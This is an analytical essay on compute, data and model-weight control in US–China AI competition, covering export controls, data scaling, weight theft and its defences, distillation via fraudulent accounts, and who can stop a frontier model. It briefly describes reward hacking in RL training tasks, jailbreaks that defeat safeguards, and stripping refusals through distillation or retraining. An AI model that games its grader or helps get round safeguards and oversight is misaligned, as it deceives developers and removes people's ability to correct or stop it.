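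Some of Huawei's earlier supply came from outside China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that Huawei obtained about three million chip dies from TSMC, enough to match roughly a million H100s. The November rule tightens the checks foundries must make on companies that order advanced chips.

SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, lacks the best machines, and outsiders disagree about how well it manages without them. Fortune (2025) cited a CSIS paper that put SMIC's yield of advanced chips at about 20 per cent and a Financial Times report that put the yield of Huawei's AI chips at 40 per cent. Doubling the yield doubles the number of working chips from the same wafers. Both figures came from early 2025, and neither had official confirmation.

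Memory probably limits China more than processors do. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making HBM3, a generation of memory that South Korean suppliers first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of what it makes is usable. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 contain Chinese-made memory, and the others depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028.

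The bank UBS nevertheless expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. Both forecasts could be right. If China cannot get foreign chips, domestic ones will make up most of what its companies buy, even if they buy far less computing power than American companies do. A rising domestic share is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed, and total output would be better evidence.

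### What the controls have changed

People who think the controls slowed China can point to what Chinese executives say. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and delay updates. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Executives have some reason to exaggerate a shortage, since it excuses slow progress, but admitting to one can also worry investors. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful", though it competes with the companies they restrict.

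Export controls explain only part of the difference in compute. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers, especially start-ups, lack capital as well as chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimated that the controls made compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. By the institute's rule, that price rise would set a developer with a fixed budget back only about two months. The estimate predates the November rule, and it fits start-ups better than Alibaba or Tencent, which have money but cannot always find chips to buy.

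The opposing case starts from the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models. *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) notes that the American lead on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between pairs of answers, fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute finds that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, now lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. But Tang Jie of the Chinese developer Zhipu warned that the true gap might be widening, because American companies keep their strongest models private, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

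Elbaum attributes much of the narrowing of the gap to distillation, which would have been just as available without the controls, so the narrowing does not show that they made Chinese developers more efficient. There is better evidence that the controls helped China's chip industry. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025, and Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary. Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that it would have favoured domestic chips even without the controls, but companies free to choose would probably have bought fewer of them. The leading Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. China has yet to make modern memory reliably, whereas Germany in 1914 could expand a process that already worked at industrial scale.

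Heim argued in early 2025 that it was too soon to judge the controls, because they affect how many chips a country can gather over years rather than whether it can train one model now. A developer with 20,000 good chips could still compete when leading models needed about that many, but not if later ones need millions. He also expected a shortage to show first in serving users. For example, the Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek's V4 model was cheap to use, but the company lacked the compute to serve large numbers of customers.

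This argument is weaker after four years than it was after two, but Chinese companies could still rent compute for nearly all of that time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the first effects of closing this route are delays at Zhipu, spare capacity in Asian data centres and a move by DeepSeek towards Huawei chips. Companies with stockpiles of chips will feel the change later. If the rule took effect on 19 November as planned, data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Models trained after that date will give a better measure of how much the lost compute mattered.

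## Whether control of data gives lasting power

People compared data with oil before they compared chips with it. According to *Data as a commodity*, a page by Britain's data regulator, the ICO, the British mathematician Clive Humby gave a speech called "Data is the new oil" to an advertisers' conference in 2006. The University of Sheffield's *Clive Humby* says part of the comparison was that raw data, like crude oil, needs processing before it is useful.

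People who repeat the phrase today usually mean that owning data brings power. The strongest version of the claim is that data creates a feedback loop. A company with exclusive data builds a better product, the product attracts more users, and the users generate more data. If each cycle increased the company's lead, a rival with as many chips could never catch up. An American court accepted much of this reasoning when it ruled against Google. It called the records of what people search for and click on "the bread and butter of Google's scale advantage", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*.

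### Sharing data without losing it

Data, unlike oil, are non-rival, meaning that one company's use doesn't leave less for others. Jones and Tonetti (2020) argue in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* that society may therefore gain if many companies use the same medical records or driving data. A company may still hoard its data for fear that a competitor will use them to displace it. Because others could use the same data, exclusive control depends on secrecy, contracts and law, and a government can end it without taking the data from the company.

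The United States and the European Union are both trying to make Google share search data with rivals. An American court ordered it to share parts of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, and in May 2026 the judge refused to suspend the order during Google's appeal, though he expected the transfers to be delayed, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Judge Keeps Heat on Google Over Search Data Sharing* (2026). In July the European Commission ordered Google to give rival search engines, and AI chatbots that search the web, anonymised data on queries, clicks and rankings from January 2027. Google has appealed and asked for interim relief, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026).

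The value of a data-sharing order depends on its details. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that Google wanted to remove more than 90% of the unique queries from the European data. Rare searches are the ones a small rival has seen least often, but they are also the most likely to identify someone. The Knight-Georgetown Institute worries that the American court narrowed its data-sharing remedy so much that it may not work.

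### Testing the loop in web search

The best evidence on the feedback loop comes from Allcott, Castillo and colleagues' *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). They ran an experiment with 2,354 desktop internet users and analysed search logs from Microsoft's Bing, and found that both links in the loop were weak.

More data improved Bing's results, but with diminishing returns. If Bing had Google's data, the share of its searches that lead to a click would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. The quality of results also had little effect on Bing's market share. When a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, they rated Bing lower, but its market share fell by only about 3.4 percentage points. That fall could be due to chance, but the true effect could also be as large as 9 points.

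Habit and unfamiliarity with Bing mattered more than Google's data in keeping users on Google. When the researchers offered Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 per cent accepted, and a third of them stayed with Bing afterwards. In the researchers' model, Bing's share rises from 11 to 24 per cent without the effects of inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality, but barely changes if it gets Google's data.

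Allcott and colleagues call the data-sharing result more speculative than the rest. Three of the five researchers had previously worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google. A search engine with few users might gain much more from Google's data than Bing, which is already large, because the first examples improve results the most. He, Kannan and colleagues point out in *Scale Effects in Web Search* (2017) that scale might matter only up to a size that any viable newcomer could reach.

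### Diminishing returns in a language model

Researchers can estimate the same effect for language models with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learned from. The best-known one comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found mistakes in one of its estimates and recalculated the constants from 240 of the results:

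loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.8172 is the error that would remain even with unlimited weights and text. For a model with 100 billion weights, the formula gives:

| Training tokens | Predicted loss | Improvement on the row above |
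|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2.087 | |
| 1 trillion | 1.974 | 0.11 |
| 10 trillion | 1.926 | 0.05 |
| 100 trillion | 1.905 | 0.02 |

Each tenfold increase in training text lowers the loss by less than half as much as the one before. A rival can also use chips to make up for missing text. Suppose the leader trains a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, and the rival has only 2.5 trillion tokens. By the formula, the rival can reach the same loss with a model of about 325 billion weights. Training that model takes about a fifth less compute, because the leader trained a small model on more text than is efficient so that it would be cheap to run. But the rival's model costs roughly three times as much to run per token.

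These numbers are only illustrative. The original models had up to about 16 billion weights and were trained on up to about 500 billion tokens, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula becomes less reliable as the run it predicts gets larger. A small change in loss can also come with a large change in a particular skill. The formula estimates the effect of adding more text of the same kind, so it can't predict what a company would gain from data on a subject its model has never seen.

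Data also lose value as they age. For predicting the next word, 100 megabytes of seven-year-old text are worth about as much as 50 megabytes of current text. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) find in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* that the rate of loss differs by topic. Where data lose value quickly, a continuous flow is worth more than a fixed stock, which favours companies with many active users over companies with large archives.

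### Which data a holder can keep to itself

| Kind of data | Can the holder keep others out? | What a rival can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Hardly at all | Copy the same pages |
| Licensed archives | While an exclusive contract lasts | License a similar archive |
| User interactions | Yes, unless a government orders sharing | Attract users or pay testers |
| Government and military records | Yes, apart from leaks and theft | Collect its own, if it has access to the same people or events |
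| Purpose-built training tasks | Yes for each task, but not for the skill it teaches | Commission similar tasks |

Owners of archives often prefer to sell to several buyers. In 2024, for example, Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google and then to OpenAI.

Government records are harder to obtain, so people often count China's as an advantage. CSET says that China's bureaucracy collects "massive amounts of data". But ITWeb Brainstorm's *It's the data, stupid* (2022) cites the analyst Benedict Evans's objection that data are many separate collections, each tied to its own use. Tax files and camera footage can help a government build systems for taxation and policing, but they do little to make a model better at programming. Estimating how much data a country has is therefore of little use without specifying the task.

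### What happened when public text began to run short

In a revised version of *Will we run out of data?* (2022) that uses data from 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast that developers will have used the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. They estimate that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, and that the useful stock is about 400 trillion after discarding low-quality text and allowing for training on the rest several times. The largest training sets had around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year, which would take them to about 330 trillion in 2028.

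Social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text, but adding all of it would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. No single developer could use all of it, because competing companies hold it and using it would violate their users' privacy.

Developers can get around the shortage by using synthetic data, which models generate. By 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or more than 36 trillion a year. Training repeatedly on such text can make a model's output more uniform and less realistic, though mixing in human text helps. Synthetic data work best when a program can check the answers. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned from computer-generated geometry problems. For a developer that makes its own data this way, access to chips matters more than access to archives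 of existing data.

Reinforcement learning has also reduced the need for new text. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the approaches that scored well. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that all the company's gains over 18 months came from post-training. Google, Anthropic and xAI still gained a lot from larger pre-training runs, so text still matters, but a developer can make large gains without finding more of it.

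### The market for training tasks

Reinforcement learning needs tasks, and there is now a market for them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter. Suppliers build "environments", such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a code repository with a bug in it, and write tasks for the model to do there. A model learns nothing from a task if it always succeeds or always fails, so buyers often want it to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. Buyers worry most about reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix.

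Most reinforcement learning (RL) tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. The company Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute to train on each one, so a task usually costs less than the compute used to train on it. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in a year, while OpenAI's projected research compute for 2026 is about $19 billion. Anthropic's actual spending may have been far lower. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates tens of millions of dollars a year for coding and computer-use environments.

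Buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive rights to a training task. Those rights cover only the task itself, so a competitor can commission a different spreadsheet task, for example, that teaches the same skill. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that the hardest part was keeping quality high as they produced more, which depends on good managers and reviewers rather than on owning anything. A developer that builds tasks in-house can keep them secret for longer. A few developers also have an extra source of ideas. For example, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can turn what its users do into training tasks.

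### Knowing about particular people

A company can use data to build better models and to learn about particular people. Jones and Tonetti deliberately leave the second use out of their theory. They study data that improve a product and are useful even when anonymous, rather than data that help a company make a better-informed decision, such as what price to charge.

A hospital's records are largely replaceable as training data, but not as a source of facts about particular patients. Ten million scans can train a model to find tumours, but removing any one of them would hardly change the model, and another hospital's scans would do nearly as well. An insurer, however, can learn whether a patient has a tumour only from her own scan. Synthetic data can supply realistic patients for training but can't reveal facts about real ones. Because training has diminishing returns, the ten-millionth record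 adds almost nothing to the model, but the holder learns as much about that patient from it as it did about the first patient from the first record.

Knowledge of individuals can remain valuable after rivals have built equally good models, and privacy rules can help a company keep that knowledge from them. An EU order requires Google to share search data, but not users' account details or full search histories, according to Mint's *Google challenges EU search-data order* (2026). Google must also blur locations and remove exact times. Rivals may be able to use the data to improve their search engines, but only Google will be able to connect years of searches with a named account.

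Personal information also goes out of date, but some kinds do so faster than others. A phone number may change within a year, while a medical diagnosis or a past bankruptcy stays true. A company whose users return every day keeps its information up to date without buying new data.

Holders of data can still lose exclusive control of it. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had copied the background-check records of 21.5 million people, and American officials suspected China. The government still had its files, but whoever took them now also had details of the relatives, debts and foreign contacts of people with access to secrets. Better chips or algorithms would not make those records obsolete, whereas a stolen model falls behind as newer ones appear.

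### Where exclusive data still decides outcomes

Exclusive data matter most for building models when the subject is narrow, examples are few and nobody can make a good substitute. A navy that has recorded a rival's submarines can train a system to recognise them, though the system may not work at all without the first few hundred recordings. A country without such recordings can't commission them from a supplier, and the accuracy of a simulation depends on the real recordings used to check it.

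Self-driving cars are a less extreme case. Jones and Tonetti argue in *Consumers should own their data* that if Tesla's customers could sell their driving data to several companies, cars would become safer and autonomous vehicles would arrive sooner. That would make sense only if competitors lack data they need. But a competitor can collect its own data by putting cars on the road, so Tesla's advantage depends on how long that takes and how much it costs.

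Some companies can also control where AI systems learn and work. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool, according to Barber and Denain. A developer can train its agent on a copy of the site, but many such copies are too buggy to be useful, and even an agent trained on a good copy needs Amazon's permission to buy anything on the real site.

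## Whether model weights can be kept from others

Governments can keep some chips from a rival, and a company can keep its users' records private for years. Model weights are harder to hold on to than chips because they are a non-rival good, expensive to make but almost free to copy. Stolen weights are also harder to recover than a stolen cargo of oil, because nobody can prove that the thief has deleted every copy.

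Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in late February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted copies, but people kept sharing the weights.

### One terabyte and what it takes to use it

A model with one trillion weights, also called parameters, fills a one-terabyte file if each weight is stored as an 8-bit number, which takes up one byte. The file fits on a portable drive that costs around $100, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in a little over two hours. The files of today's leading models are probably several times larger, according to Toner's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*.

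If the model uses every weight for every token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations by the rule of thumb for training runs. H100s working at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed would need about 63 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $160 million at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour. Many large models are cheaper to train because they use only some of their weights at a time. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion weights but uses 32 billion for each token, and by the same arithmetic its final training run would cost about $5 million. Neither figure includes staff or failed experiments. The software entrepreneur Andy Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the full cost of a new frontier model runs into billions of dollars.

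Running one copy of the model takes 16 H100s. The number needed to serve the public is

chips = tokens per second demanded × chips per copy ÷ tokens per second from each copy

If 100 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day, together they use about 11.6 million tokens a second. If each copy of the model produces 5,000 tokens a second across all its users, the service needs about 2,300 copies and 37,000 chips.

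| Task | What it takes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the file | A one-terabyte drive | $100 |
| Run one copy | 16 H100s | $480,000 |
| Train the model, final run only | 63 million chip-hours | $160 million |
| Serve 100 million people | 37,000 H100s | $1.1 billion |

The last row assumes that demand is the same all day, so a real service would need more. Models that reason at length also need more. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim points out that a model that takes ten seconds to answer instead of one keeps its chips busy ten times as long. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run a large service.

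### Theft and leaks

A developer can lose exclusive use of its weights through theft, through a leak by an insider or partner, or by choosing to publish them. Even if the weights stay secret, it can lose its advantage if a rival distils the model or works out the same methods independently.

The standard work on theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), written for RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It also defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders. Level 5 should withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with up to a thousand specialists and a budget of up to $1 billion. Nevo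 and colleagues thought that no developer could reach level 5 at the time, and that getting there would take years and help from government security agencies.

Developers do not publicly state which security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker adds that some weights are still on researchers' own machines, though developers increasingly keep them in data centres. Anthropic has been more specific than most. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard meant to stop criminal groups from stealing the weights. The standard explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that target the company.

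Outside reviewers are mostly pessimistic. Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, concluded in 2025 that every American AI data centre was vulnerable to Chinese espionage, but the finding is hard to check because the consultancy redacted parts of its report. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that American developers remained vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

One way developers can make weights harder to steal is to limit how fast data leaves their machines, because the weights are a much larger file than the text a model produces. A copy of a model that produces 5,000 tokens a second sends out only about 20 kilobytes of text a second. If the developer limits each machine to that rate, moving a terabyte of weights out through one machine would take about 19 months. Anthropic's 2025 standard included limits of this kind.

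The known thefts from AI companies involved secrets other than a frontier model's weights. Toner lists a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, a Google engineer convicted in January 2026 of taking documents about the company's AI chips, and hackers who took four terabytes from Mercor, a supplier of training data. This is only mildly reassuring, since a state that had stolen weights would have good reason to keep quiet.

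Partners can leak weights too. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model.

Methods are even harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep the weights on a few guarded machines, but its methods are in code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some are simple enough to pass on in a brief conversation or by letting someone see a screen. A rival that learns a method still has to pay for its own training run, but it can use the method in every later model, while stolen weights go out of date.

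### How distillation works

Developers routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. In the original method, which Google researchers developed in 2015, the student learned to match the probability that the teacher gave to each possible answer. Outsiders usually see only the text that a language model produces, so they work differently:

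1. The developer collects questions and tasks in the subjects it wants to improve.
2. It sends them to the teacher and records the answers, including any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It throws out answers that fail a check, such as code that does not run.
4. It trains the student to predict the recorded answers, token by token.
5. It usually continues with reinforcement learning, sometimes with the teacher grading the student's attempts.

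The error that training reduces in the fourth step is

loss = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, while one it gave 0.9 adds only 0.11. Training changes the student's weights so that the teacher's answers become more likely.

A model trained on another model's outputs learns ways of working through a problem as well as particular answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's experiments, models distilled this way gained dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied text contained little about either. It does not give the size of the gain.

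Distillation transfers little of the teacher model's knowledge of subjects that its answers didn't cover. Toner stresses that distillation is only one part of training a model. It lets a developer speed up or skip some stages, but the developer still needs a base model, chips and people who can run the remaining stages. Distillation also leaves out most of the teacher's safeguards. Some are filters on the owner's servers, so they never appear in the answers, and the copying developer can delete any refusals before training.

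### The accusations of 2026

According to congressional testimony by Mahmood, OpenAI sent a House committee a memo in February 2026 accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling American models. The same month, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it does not sell in China. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

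In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers and gave much higher numbers for some of them. The last column shows each count divided by the length of its period.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
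| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic gave no counts for the other two, SenseTime and MiniMax. It said that SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax had set up a shell company that resold access to American models.

These counts are a poor measure of how much the student models learned. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly used Claude to answer some of their own customers' requests, so those exchanges were not only to train models. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

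In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

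China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said they reflected American "anxiety and double standards", according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. It also said distillation was a common practice, including in the United States. In CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the translators note that the ministry had earlier made both arguments, denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models and defending distillation in general. DeepSeek had previously said that it did not intentionally train its V3 model on text generated by OpenAI's models, according to Shepparton News. This does not rule out that pages copied from the web included such text.

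Distillation is common, but that does not rebut the charge of using fake accounts to get around a seller's terms. However, Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records it relies on. The advisory makes it more likely that large campaigns took place, but it is weaker evidence of how much they helped.

### How much distillation helps

The three agencies describe distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and says the public evidence does not settle how much it contributes. Beren, an AI researcher, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that text from a frontier model gives a student model a very good start in learning to reason, but that Chinese progress would continue without it. The Institute for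 Progress's rough estimate of distillation's contribution, about half the gap, lies between these views.

A distilled model's test scores can also overstate its ability. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memo that distilled models can appear to match the originals "on select benchmarks", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A distilled model trained on questions like those in a test may do well on that test and still fail at longer or less familiar work.

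A developer can protect a model from distillation by not selling access to it. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the general public. But Anthropic earns its money by selling access, so the models that earn the most are also the easiest to distil. Stricter checks for distillation also catch honest customers. The advisory suggests that developers quietly give worse answers to suspected copiers, but The Next Web objects that some innocent customers would get worse answers too. Konwinski recounts that Anthropic dropped a similar policy after researchers complained.

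Even perfect security would only delay rivals, because it cannot stop them from making the same discoveries. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one developer jumps ahead and others then work out what it did. It finds that in each generation, open models have taken half as long as in the one before to match the first closed model. Some of that speed comes from distillation, so the trend does not show how fast rivals would catch up on their own.

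### What a copy lacks

Someone who takes a copy of a model's weights gets the model's abilities at that time. The owner keeps releasing better versions, trained partly on what its users do. The copy stays the same unless its new holder has the staff and chips to improve it. A holder with skilled engineers can retrain the model for its own purposes and remove its safeguards.

A company that openly sold a service based on stolen weights would also risk lawsuits, prosecution and sanctions, and its customers and cloud suppliers might share some of that risk. A state intelligence service faces much less of this risk because it can use the model in secret. Published weights come with a licence, so companies can build on them openly.

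A copy gives its holder the most power when the work needs few chips and the ability is not for sale. Suppose an intelligence service steals the trillion-weight model while its owner is keeping it private because it is so good at finding software flaws. The service can run 100 copies on 1,600 H100s, which cost about $50 million. If each copy handles 100 tasks at once, the service has 10,000 AI agents looking for weaknesses in other countries' systems. Once the owner starts selling access to the model, the stolen copy's main remaining advantages over a subscription are that the owner cannot monitor it, refuse a request or switch it off.

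A copy of the weights alone would be of little use to a company that wanted to take over the owner's business. The company would also need tens of thousands of chips, a legal right to the model and a way to keep up with the owner's next version. A government with only 16 suitable chips could run a single copy of the model, which might help a ministry but would not change the country's position relative to other states.

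Published weights become available to everyone at the same time, so they give no user an advantage over another with as many chips and equally good staff. But they make users less dependent on the developer. A hospital that runs a published model on its own machines can keep using it whatever the developer or the developer's government decides, though it will depend on the developer again when it wants a better version.

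### Open weights and concentrated power

Konwinski argues that a few private companies now decide who may work on frontier AI and what they may research, and that this concentration is itself a danger. He compares AI with the early internet, where engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed open systems that anyone could build on without permission. He also thinks AI will be safer if more researchers can examine the best models and find their faults. He proposes a publicly and privately funded research commons with its own computing power, but does not want openness "at all costs".

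Publishing weights spreads abilities more evenly than it spreads power. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute could run far more copies of a published model than anyone else could. The internet comparison is weak here because an ordinary computer was enough to put up a website in the 1990s, while running a trillion-weight model takes half a million dollars' worth of chips. Konwinski's commons is meant to address this inequality, though he concedes it could not match the largest developers' budgets.

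Opponents of releasing weights worry that safeguards will be removed and that a lead will be lost. Anthropic argues that if developers publish distilled models, dangerous abilities will spread beyond any government's control. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests. OpenAI tried to measure this risk before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It retrained the larger model to be better at biology and hacking, and judged that the result still fell below the company's threshold for high risk. The models were also weaker than the best ones OpenAI was selling, so releasing them gave up little of its lead.

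The leading AI developer has the most to lose by publishing its best model, while a follower has no lead to lose and can gain users. Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models, and 80,000 Hours notes that this has made them popular even in the United States but leaves them with little income. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated it as a strategic problem for Washington, even though newer American systems were on the way. A follower that publishes a nearly equal model lowers the price the leader can charge and makes it harder for the leader's government to deny other countries access to such models.

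If a rival will publish an equally capable model within months, the leader gains only those months by keeping its weights secret. For most uses, that lead is a commercial advantage. If the model finds flaws in software, banks, hospitals and governments can also use the time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. The developer then decides which of them get access first, and Konwinski objects that private companies should not make that decision alone.

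## Who can give orders to a frontier AI system, and who can stop it

A developer that keeps its weights secret still shares control of its model with its cloud supplier, its customers, its board and its government. Most of them can do only a few things with the model.

### Ten layers of control

The table describes a frontier model that a developer keeps secret and sells over the internet. Contracts and local law change the details.

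| Layer | Can start | Can alter | Can see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | Nothing directly | The software that runs the chips | Who bought the chips, and sometimes where they are | New deliveries, but rarely chips already sold |
| Data-centre owner | The building's power and cooling | How much power each hall gets | Electricity use | The machines, within minutes |
| Cloud operator | Machines for a customer | Each customer's share of capacity | Accounts, payments and traffic | A customer's access |
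| Developer's staff | Training runs and new copies | Weights, filters and standing instructions | Customers' requests, within company policy | Any copy on machines they run |
| Executives | Projects and releases | Usage rules and priorities | What staff report | Whole products |
| Board and investors | A search for new executives | Goals and budgets | What executives report | An executive's employment, or new funding |
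| Government | Purchases and, under some laws, compulsory orders | Legal limits | What the law lets it inspect | Sales, exports and access |
| Business customer | Its own service | Instructions and tools in that service | Its users' conversations | Its own service |
| User | Single tasks | The wording of a request | The answers | The conversation |
| The model | Steps within a task | How it does the task | Whatever its instructions and tools show it | Its own work, by refusing |

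One company can occupy several layers. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), and it resells Anthropic's models through its cloud.

Executives have wide authority, but they can alter a model only through their staff, and an employee with the right access can sometimes change it without their approval. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation. Users noticed quickly because the replies were odd.

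The model belongs on the list because its training still shapes what it does after the developer has handed it over. A model trained to refuse a kind of request will usually go on refusing it on a customer's own machines. Users can sometimes get past such limits by "jailbreaking", which means wording a request so that the safeguards fail.

### Finding who commands

It is easier to establish who controls a particular action than who controls a system. The analysis takes five steps:

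1. Name the action. "Stop serving customers abroad" is specific enough, but "control the model" is not.
2. List everyone whose work or consent the action needs.
3. List everyone else who could block it.
4. Estimate how long the action would take, and how long it would take to block it.
5. Ask who would notice, and whether they would notice in time to respond.

An actor can direct an action if it can order, persuade or replace everyone whose help it needs before anyone else blocks the action. Vetoing an action requires much less, because the actor only has to control one thing the others can't do without, such as the electricity supply.

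If an action needs the consent of six parties who decide independently, and each is 90 per cent likely to agree, the chance that all six agree is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. In practice they rarely decide independently, because one law can bind several of them and employees influence each other. An actor can improve its chances by reducing the number of people whose consent it needs, as a ruler does by replacing officials with AI systems.

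The fifth step often decides the result. If a chief executive withdrew a popular model, every customer would know within minutes, and the board could step in. If the same executive wanted the model to favour the company's own products slightly, a few engineers could make the change in days, and customers might never detect it. The board has the formal power to veto either decision, but it can't veto one it doesn't know about.

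### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

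The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, whose statements Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that export controls were then a reluctant last resort.

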